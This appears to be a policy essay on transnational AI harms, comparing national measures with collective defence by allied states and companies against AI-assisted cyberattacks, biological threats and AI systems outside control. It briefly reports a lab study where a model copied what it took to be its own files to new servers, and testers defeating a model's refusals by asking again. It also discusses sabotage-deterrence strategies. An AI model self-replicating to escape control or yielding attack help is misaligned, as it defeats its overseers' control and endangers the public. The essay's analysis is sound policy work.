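# International cooperation against transnational AI harms: can national defences suffice?

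## How AI harms cross borders, and what defence can mean

Transnational AI harm is damage that people in one country suffer from an artificial intelligence (AI) system developed, run or misused in another. A criminal in one country can use a model built by a company in a second to break into a hospital network in a third. Some of these harms are small and slow. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, after the chatbot falsely tied the mayor to a foreign bribery scandal. The harms at issue here are larger and can occur within hours or days, well before a court or a diplomat could act.

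Whether a state can protect itself from transnational AI harms on its own is contested. A national measure is anything a state does under its own authority, such as licensing AI companies, controlling exports, defending networks or running emergency services. Collective defence means that several states share warnings, tools, rules or responses, and does not imply a military alliance. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) holds that no single country can meet global challenges alone, and treats export controls as an obstacle to the cooperation it wants. Tran reaches a similar view from liability law, arguing that purely national responses to the worst harms are "structurally inadequate" because courts and compensation schemes stop at the border. The case for national defence is that a state commands police, courts and engineers only at home, that agreements with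 rivals take years, and that a well-prepared country might withstand harms it cannot prevent. Neither position can be tested when stated this broadly, because much depends on what the harm is, how fast it moves and at which point somebody tries to stop it.

States also differ greatly in computing power and expertise. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States accounts for 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China for 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. For nearly every government, then, the source of the danger is abroad.

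### Three routes across a border

**Cyberattacks** are the fastest way for AI harms to cross borders. Data cross a border in a fraction of a second, so the speed of an attack depends on how long the intruder takes to choose a target, find a flaw in its software, get in and move through the network. AI shortens that work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes a contest in which an AI agent (a system that plans and uses software tools on its own) found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. The report covers evidence up to December 2025, by which time nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out from start to finish.

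Models have improved since then. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the best freely downloadable model matched a leading commercial one up to step 11 and then stalled. One run cost about $85 with the commercial model and an estimated $1.19 with the cheapest downloadable one. The simulated network has no human defenders, so a well-guarded company would be harder to attack than these results suggest.

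Several states could interrupt such an attack. The developer's state can require the company to watch for misuse and close accounts, and the state where the attacker operates can arrest them. The victim's state can ensure that flaws are patched and backups stay offline. An arrest takes weeks at best, so only the developer and the victim are likely to be able to interrupt the attack in its first hours.

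AI **help with biological weapons** comes as text, so it arrives at once. Obtaining materials, making the agent and releasing it probably takes weeks or months. If the agent is contagious, an infected traveller can then carry it to another continent within a day, often before falling ill. The evidence that models can give good technical advice is fairly strong. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found models ahead of PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols. How much this helps a novice in a real laboratory is less clear. Early trials found little or no effect and a later one found substantial help, on harmless stand-in tasks.

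The slow middle stage gives more states a chance to intervene. A state that hosts a seller of synthetic DNA can require the seller to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and the state where the laboratory is located can inspect it. Once the agent is loose, defence is limited to detection, quarantine and medicine, mostly in the countries where people are falling ill.

**AI systems that act outside their operators' control** are the least certain route. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for cases where nobody controls a system and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It names three conditions: the system can undermine control, it tends to use that ability, and it is deployed where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree widely on how likely loss of control is, and some think it implausible. The report judged that the systems of 2025 lacked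 the ability to undermine control. In July 2026 the United Nations panel wrote that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and that cases of disobedience are accumulating.

Such a system would cross a border by copying itself. A large model might be one terabyte, which would take about 13 minutes to send over a ten-gigabit line. In one laboratory study, researchers gave a model files that they presented as its own, and it copied them to new servers. In other tests, models failed at more routine steps, such as passing the identity checks required to rent computing power. The operator and its home state can switch the system off before it copies itself, but shutting down each copy afterwards depends on the state that hosts its data centre.

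### Frontier and open-weight models

How many states must act at the source depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine what the model does. Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Most are closed, which means the company keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send it requests. The company can monitor those requests, ban a customer, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model.

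The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can run them. Poorer countries and independent researchers gain a lot from this. But the developer cannot recall the weights once they are published. A hosting site can delete its copy, which stops casual users, but copies on private machines remain. Their owners can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and they receive fixes only if they choose to install them. Even without retraining, the refusals may be weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, sometimes declined AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers overcame this by asking again.

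How far open-weight models trail the frontier matters a great deal for national defence. AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months for hacking skills, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives 3 to 12 months, depending on the skill. The gap may not be closing steadily. AISI warned that its figure did not predict whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a later joint British and American test found that Kimi K3, the next leading Chinese open-weight model, was well behind the top American models on hacking. Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without objecting.

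AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. A government that restricts a dangerous model to one company therefore gains a delay, as long as nobody steals the weights. Theft would have the same effect as publication, but sooner.

### Four stages of defence

*Source control* prevents harm at the place where somebody builds, stores or offers a dangerous model. It covers testing before release, safeguards, and security against theft. Only the state with authority over the developer can impose it.

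*Denial of access at the border* works in two directions. Export controls keep chips or models from leaving, while filters, parcel checks and quarantines keep harms from coming in. Denial works better for physical things than for data, because weights are files that anyone can copy, and an attacker abroad can rent a server inside the target country so that the attack looks like domestic traffic.

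*Domestic resilience* is a country's ability to absorb, detect and recover from harm whose source it does not control. A state can build it without other countries' agreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists measures such as splitting networks into sealed sections, early-warning systems for outbreaks and stockpiles of medicine, but finds little concrete evidence of how well they work against AI harms. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* puts more weight on resilience because prevention is showing gaps. Those gaps strengthen the case for building resilience but are not evidence that it will work.

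*Response after the event* means finding the source, warning others, developing a remedy and shutting down whatever is still running. Unlike resilience, which happens at home, response often needs access to something on another state's territory. Tran observes that complex, fast-moving crises tempt governments to act alone, but also push them to coordinate because the drawbacks of acting alone are visible.

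| Stage | Cyberattack | Biological weapon | System outside control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source control | Developer's state: monitoring, closing accounts | Developer's state: safeguards. DNA seller's state: screening orders | Developer's state: testing, containment, shutdown |
| Denial at the border | Victim's state: filtering traffic | Victim's state: parcel checks, quarantine | Host state: identity checks on foreign customers for computing power |
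| Domestic resilience | Victim's state: patches, offline backups | Victim's state: early detection, stockpiles | Victim's state: human fallback for vital services |
| Response | Attacker's state: arrest. Any capable state: a patch | Any capable state: a vaccine | Every state that hosts a copy: shutdown |

### Weakest-link and best-shot goods

The table mixes tasks that a single capable state can do for everyone with tasks at which every state must succeed. Economists have a vocabulary for the difference. A public good is something that benefits everyone once it exists, and where one person's benefit takes nothing from another's. The textbook treatment adds up what each participant contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the total often forms differently. If X is the protection that everybody gets and x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n participants,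 then:

- under the ordinary rule, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ;
- for a *weakest-link good*, X = min(x₁, …, xₙ), so the least careful participant sets the level for all, as with a chain in which each person looks after one link;
- for a *best-shot good*, X = max(x₁, …, xₙ), so the single best effort sets the level.

Scott Barrett applied the idea to states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). In a review of the book, Anomaly (2009) recounts Barrett's examples. One country could save the rest by building a system to deflect an asteroid. Eradicating polio takes every country, because the disease can spread again from any place where it remains. Protecting the ozone layer lies in between, since it requires most of the large polluters to take part but not small countries such as Monaco.

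A simple calculation shows how much the two kinds differ. Suppose each state has a 99% chance of keeping a danger contained through a given year. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, for 20 states, and 0.99¹⁹⁰, or 15%, for 190 states, roughly the whole world. To raise the chance for 190 states above 80%, each state would have to be about 99.9% reliable.

If five states each look for a cure and each has an independent 30% chance of finding one, all five fail with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%, so at least one succeeds with probability 83%. Adding participants makes a best-shot good like this more secure, whereas it makes a weakest-link good less secure.

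Much of the dispute over source control is thus about the number of participants. If the United States and China were the only two states where anyone could train a frontier model, 99% reliability in each would give 98% reliability for the pair. If a developer publishes the weights, the number of states that must contain the model rises from two towards 190.

These figures assume that a failure in one state makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely, which is doubtful for AI. As Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, institutions that depend on the same models and infrastructure can fail together. If all states succeeded or failed together, the chance that all 190 contain the danger would rise from 15% to 99%, and the chance that at least one of five finds a cure would fall from 83% to 30%. If states moved together half the time and independently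 the other half, both chances would be about 57%. Correlation therefore improves the odds for a weakest-link good, but when a failure does come, it hits every state at once and leaves no unharmed neighbour to help. Attackers can also choose where to operate. One who looks for the laxest jurisdiction will find it, and every state is then only as well protected as the worst one, whatever the average.

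Hirshleifer found that the incentive to free ride is stronger for best-shot goods than for weakest-link goods. In a weakest-link situation, participants who slack reduce their own protection along with everyone else's, so they gain little by leaving the work to others. In a best-shot situation, everyone would rather somebody else paid for the cure. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) supported this in laboratory experiments, with the least free riding on weakest-link goods and the most on best-shot goods.

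The encouraging half of that result holds only if every participant loses from its own carelessness, but in AI development a participant may profit from it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, so one firm's caution protects nobody if the other races. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, both racing and restraint are stable at intermediate risk, and only restraint is stable at high risk. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built. The model is about firms, and Fudenberg and Koh say only that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

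### One harm, several answers

Defending against a single harm can require different types of public good at different stages. For a biological weapon, source control is close to a weakest-link good, because one DNA seller that does not screen orders, or one model published without safeguards, can undo everyone else's precautions. Discovering a vaccine is a best-shot good, but making and administering enough doses is ordinary national work, and a country that cannot do it gains little from another's discovery.

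The same is true of software flaws. Keeping a capable hacking model away from criminals requires every holder of the model to be careful, but a single company in any country can find a flaw and write a patch that the whole world can use. Each country then has to get the patch installed, which its government can arrange without a treaty.

If an AI system is outside its operators' control, a single competent laboratory could detect the problem and warn everyone, which makes detection a best-shot good. Shutting the system down is a weakest-link task because every state that hosts a copy has to find it and switch it off. If one state cannot or will not do so, the system keeps running.

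## The case for relying on national measures

No single government can shut down an AI system that has copied itself into many countries, but people who favour national measures argue that one government can do most protective work alone, and that it does better to act where it has authority than to wait for some 190 others. They offer four arguments. Frontier development happens in so few countries that a few governments can control it. Resilience protects a population wherever an attack comes from. Governments can pass laws faster than they can agree on treaties, and courts can enforce those laws. Global rules may bind careful countries while reckless ones ignore them. No single author makes all four arguments, and some who make one reject another.

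### A few governments can control the source

The United States and China hold most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and such machines are hard to conceal. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, point out that frontier training takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. The supply chain for the best chips is also fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja use these facts to argue that states could sabotage each other's projects. The facts also support ordinary regulation, because a government can inspect, license or cut off power to a frontier data centre on its soil without asking anyone abroad.

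Export controls extend this reach to developers in other countries. A company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to export a listed product from the United States, and the department can refuse. An October 2023 rule restricts AI chips mainly by "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Selling a chip that scores 4,800 or above to China requires a licence. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training frontier models at the time, scores about 15,800. The US government also claims authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American tools or software, and it restricts sales of chipmaking machines.

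These controls slow a rival down but don't stop it. Smugglers get some chips through, and a developer can rent computing power in a third country. Governments can also relax the controls, as the US Commerce Department did in January 2026 when it began to consider sales of Nvidia's newer H200 to China case by case. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so the controls barely affect a criminal who downloads an open-weight model.

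Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a similar point in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They accept chip controls as a modest way for a country to protect its lead, but they think the controls are far less effective at keeping dangerous capabilities out of circulation, because open-weight models and paid access put the public within a few months of the frontier. The cost of matching an existing model also falls over time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power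 than GPT-3 by 2024.

A few governments can therefore plausibly control the newest models, but their control over any given level of capability weakens as others catch up. The argument is strongest for dangers that come only from the most capable models at the time.

### Resilience works wherever the attack comes from

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, and that governments should prepare for harm instead of limiting who can have powerful AI. They recommend measures such as protecting a free press, setting up early-warning systems, requiring reports of AI failures, and giving software developers incentives to use AI defensively.

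Critics of limits on AI models, which they call nonproliferation, object that this approach depends on a single barrier. If somebody leaks the weights of a restricted model or discovers a much cheaper way to train one, the barrier fails for every country at once. Restriction also concentrates the market. When thousands of applications rely on the same model, one flaw exposes all of them, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Defences close to the victim work equally well whether the attacker's model came from the United States or China.

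Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: somebody develops a capability, it becomes available, somebody uses it, an initial harm follows, and the harm has a wider impact. Source control acts on the first two steps, and the defences they call societal adaptation act on the last three. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving access to secret files. The manufacturer can defend itself without knowing which country the criminal is in. It can make the attempt harder by keeping staff names and contact details private, and less likely to succeed by training its staff and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that whatever the criminal steals is less useful to a buyer.

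Screening of DNA orders applies the same idea to biology. Laboratories usually buy synthetic DNA from specialised companies. A company that screens compares each order with a database of sequences from dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and verifies who the customer is. If there is a match, an employee checks whether the customer has a legitimate use, and can refuse the order. In 2024 the White House issued a framework that steered federally funded researchers towards sellers that screen, and in May 2025 it ordered a revision. Narayanan and Kapoor favour better screening partly because it also catches people who never used AI. But a national rule covers only sellers at home and buyers who need public money, so screening remains a weakest-link good.

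AI-assisted patching depends much less on other governments. A model reads a program's code, flags a likely flaw and writes an input that triggers it, which proves the flaw is real. It then drafts a fix. The program's developers test and review the change before releasing it, and each user has to install it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to help defenders more than attackers, because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. They cite the precedent of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. Although anyone could download them, they became mainly tools of defence.

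By 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were more cautious. In a later essay, they accept that AI might upset the balance between attack and defence, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies face real risk. Patches are becoming quicker to write, but a hospital can take weeks to install one, and in the meantime an attacker can study the published fix to learn which flaw to exploit.

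Resilience also requires more of a government than restriction does. A president can restrict a model by issuing an order to a few companies, but making a country resilient requires the legislature to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and utilities to do the work. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US federal government is bad at this, and they think it explains why officials keep turning to restrictions.

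Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weakest against an AI system outside its operators' control. They regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by pursuing aims its makers did not intend, as speculative. They also concede that some of their measures, such as publishing more models openly, might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Writers on resilience do not say that a country can manage entirely alone. Narayanan and Kapoor include more international cooperation among their measures. Bernardi and colleagues suggest international justice agreements against cyberterrorists, and present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI development.

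### National law is quicker and has courts behind it

California lawmakers introduced and passed SB 53 in 2025, a year after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All covered companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

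New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it too requires safety frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first US state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

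OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California, so a single state legislature can set rules for much of the world's frontier AI development. The federal government can also act directly on one company, as it did in June 2026 with an order on Anthropic's models.

Treaties look slow compared with national measures. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, a permanent inspectorate and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck that AI lacks. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that traditional arms control suits AI. In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they argue that military and civilian AI are often identical in function, so inspectors would have to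 look into a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. They still favour cooperation, however, and propose a cartel of leading states and companies.

Passing a law quickly does not necessarily produce a quick response to an incident. An AI-assisted cyberattack can be over within hours, so a report filed three or 15 days later comes too late to stop it, though it helps officials prepare for the next one. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million revenue threshold. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government but does not provide for warning other countries, where the victims may be. The three laws give regulators much better information about developers but do little to interrupt a harm that is already spreading across a border.

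### Global rules may bind only the careful

President Donald Trump rejected global AI rules at the November 2026 summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies, in Shenzhen. Trump, who calls AI "super intelligence", described it as almost completely good, with some bad elements that need careful management. "We oppose any form of robust regulation," he said (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that he also vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) contrasts Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi Jinping's call to keep AI under human control.

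The speech defends a country's freedom to act alone, which is only part of the case for national measures. It leaves open whether a country will use that freedom to protect anyone, and Trump announced no order, bill or other measure to deal with the bad elements. Taken literally, his remarks count against SB 53 as much as against a treaty.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that criminals can ignore a licensing rule, so the burden falls on companies willing to obey it and on their customers. They add that restrictions take useful tools away from defenders. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a developer removing a model's knowledge of virology, which may hinder a terrorist but also students and scientists who work on disease. They also expect some countries to remain permissive whatever the others decide.

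Narayanan and Kapoor find encryption the most telling precedent. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software because it would help criminals communicate in secret, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later reversed those restrictions. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping, which a lasting ban would have held back.

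The objection that bad actors will disobey a treaty applies to national restrictions too. A criminal can ignore an American licensing rule just as easily, so somebody who relies on licensing and export controls at home cannot consistently reject a treaty for this reason. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licences for AI models whoever issues them. The argument for resilience avoids the inconsistency because resilience does not depend on bad actors obeying rules.

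### Threatening sabotage instead of signing treaties

A government that distrusts treaties but fears a rival's AI could threaten to wreck that AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (the former Google chief) and Alexandr Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI), proposes a doctrine based on such threats. The doctrine is called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

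As Hendrycks and Khoja restate the argument, a country that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, might develop weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project either way. They could begin with espionage and cyberattacks and, if those failed, move on to physical attacks on data centres. Unlike nuclear retaliation, these attacks would come before the harm. Since every government can foresee this response, none makes an open bid for dominance. The clearest trigger for an attack would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no humans involved.

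In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues that nobody would believe a threat by the United States or China to strike the other's AI sites. He says neither country could hit hundreds of sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Neither would know when to strike, because AI progress comes in many small steps and spies would report it unreliably. The two governments might start a war by mistake if each watched the other for a threshold that nobody can define.

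Hendrycks and Khoja had already replied to earlier critics, including colleagues of Mazarr's at RAND. They say that the race itself creates the danger of war, and that governments are less likely to misread each other if they have discussed in advance how they would respond to particular provocations. They argue that deterrence does not need an exact threshold, and point out that American generals have never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. They also expect recursive self-improvement by AI to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene.

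The power grid is weak evidence, since nobody knows whether the threat or a lack of interest has kept attackers away. The reply is more convincing on vagueness than on whether a country could carry out the threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. Other advocates of national measures recommend the opposite. Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden the American AI industry so that nobody gains by striking first, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making it more resilient. Leaving projects open to sabotage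 also conflicts with source control, because the security that stops thieves from copying a model's weights keeps saboteurs out too.

Sabotage would address only one kind of danger, since threats against a rival's data centres would not stop a small group with a downloaded model. James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, doubts that even very advanced AI would allow a safe first strike against a nuclear power, and worries more about small groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction. MAIM is also not fully unilateral. Hendrycks and Khoja say its minimal forms need no new treaties, but its more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

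### Countries with no source to control

These measures suit the United States and China far better than Portugal or Peru. Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate and no leverage over the chip supply chain, and they could not credibly threaten an American or Chinese data centre. Their remaining option is resilience, which requires money and skilled people.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, offers the most hopeful answer. Jackson argues that a country that stays out of the AI race avoids its enormous cost, can learn from early adopters' mistakes, and can buy the technology once it has matured. What matters in the long run is the benefit of AI minus the cost of accidents, misuse and disruption, so a late adopter that manages risk slightly better could overtake the leader. Jackson's example is a runner-up whose costs are 5% lower.

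How quickly a follower overtakes the leader depends on how much harm AI does. If AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year and does the leader harm worth 90, the leader gains 10 a year. A follower that suffers 5% less harm gains 14.5 a year, so even if it starts two years late, it is ahead after about six and a half years. If the leader's harm is only 50, the follower gains 52.5 a year against the leader's 50 and needs 42 years to catch up. Careful risk management therefore gives a follower a quick advantage only where AI does a great deal of damage. But those are also the conditions in which Jackson expects damage to spread across borders, and this calculation leaves out any harm the follower suffers from other countries' AI before adopting its own. In Jackson's worst scenario, countries that get little benefit from AI are harmed by how others use it.

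Small countries can still take some useful measures cheaply, such as keeping backups offline, training hospital staff to work without computers and installing patches written elsewhere. Open-weight models also help, and Narayanan and Kapoor want AI to be widely available partly to aid defence. The cheapest open-weight model in the AI Security Institute's tests cost so little to run that a small country's hospitals could afford to probe their own networks with it, although criminals can run it for the same price.

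This partly answers the objection. A small state can act on its own authority to reduce the damage from an attack, but the patches, vaccines and models it relies on mostly come from abroad. If a foreign company or government decides to share a fix late, or to give it to its own citizens first, the small state cannot change that through national measures.

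## The case for defence by groups of allied states and companies

A small state cannot force a foreign company to hand over a patch, but it can agree in advance with friendly governments and companies on what each will share and when. Supporters of collective defence want these agreements made now. Allies can make them without trusting China or Russia or waiting for either to sign, and agencies that already work together can start at once.

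Pooling matters because experts are scarce. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, an essay for Stanford University's Hoover Institution, observe that a handful of private companies hold most of the money and skill for evaluating AI. Eric Schmidt, who also proposed MAIM, co-wrote the essay. He and his co-authors want allies to pool expertise, research results, energy and capital. They also point out that the United States and the Soviet Union took 18 years to reach their first nuclear arms agreement. The British and American AI institutes, by contrast, were jointly testing companies' models about a year after the institutes were created.

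### Warnings

The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a statement of 22 June, the heads of its cyber security agencies warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They asked the leaders of organisations to take five steps:

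- connect fewer systems to the outside world;
- install patches faster;
- deal with old software that its makers no longer support;
- limit who can log in to critical systems;
- rehearse for a breach.

The agencies admitted that none of this is new. They also urged organisations to use AI in their own defence.

All five steps are forms of domestic resilience that each organisation has to take itself. The agencies announced no joint fund or emergency team and made no specific request to AI developers. They contributed a shared judgement, which a water company's security chief can show to a board reluctant to pay for new software. They also share information about threats, so a member that is attacked can alert the other four.

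A warning is most valuable while a flaw is still secret. By custom, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's developer privately and publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. In the meantime, a hospital may be running the faulty program without knowing about the flaw. An ally warned early could disconnect the program or watch it closely. But each additional person told might leak the flaw, so governments have good reason to keep the most useful warnings within a small group.

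### Joint testing

An international network of government bodies that test AI has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025), the new name reflects the group's focus on measuring and evaluating models.

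The members ran three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry. A group is well suited to this work because few institutes have staff who can judge answers in many languages. The third covered AI agents, and the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among its subjects.

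In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose a test, keep results comparable and draw out everything a model can do. Comparable results help small countries because a government that trusts another's method can use the results without repeating the test.

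The network improves methods, but better methods alone do not stop an attack. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible but withhold sensitive details about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. A threatened ally would want those details most, so allies need a more private channel for sharing them.

American commitment is also uncertain. The published accounts of the second and third tests name every member except the United States. But the American institute hosted a network meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, wrote afterwards that the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026).

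### Early access to a powerful model

Anthropic set up the most ambitious arrangement. In April 2026 the company announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The flaws it found included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Instead of releasing the model generally, Anthropic gave it to selected defenders so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also received access.

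In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access. In October Anthropic moved the members into a larger programme, which has three levels of access and takes applications from security teams.

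Expansion adds defenders but makes secrets harder to keep. If each partner independently had a 99% chance of keeping its access and findings secure for a year, there would be a 61% chance that all 50 early partners did so, and a 13% chance that all 200 did. The damage from one failure would probably be limited, though. Partners never hold the model's weights, so Anthropic can close a compromised account, and a failure at a partner that searches its own code would mainly expose that partner's own flaws.

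By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical in those projects. They confirmed that about 91% were real and that 62% were high or critical.

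Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. That count came early in the 90-day period, but some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Business customers using a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

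Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger after nearly five months. Of 26,153 suspected flaws, the ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Maintainers had received reports of fewer than a tenth. Of the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but the figures come from Anthropic's records. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and objects that Anthropic withholds details and asks people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but until it publishes them, outsiders cannot judge most of its results.

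Glasswing therefore supports the case for collective defence much better on finding software flaws than on fixing them. A single company can search the world's most important software and share what it finds, as one would expect of a best-shot good. But checking each report, writing a fix and getting users to install it still takes many people in many places. Giving more partners access to the model lengthens the queue of reports unless somebody also pays for that work.

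### Help for those who cannot pay

On 27 August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). TechInformed reported that the letter later had more than 150 signatories, including major banks and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models.

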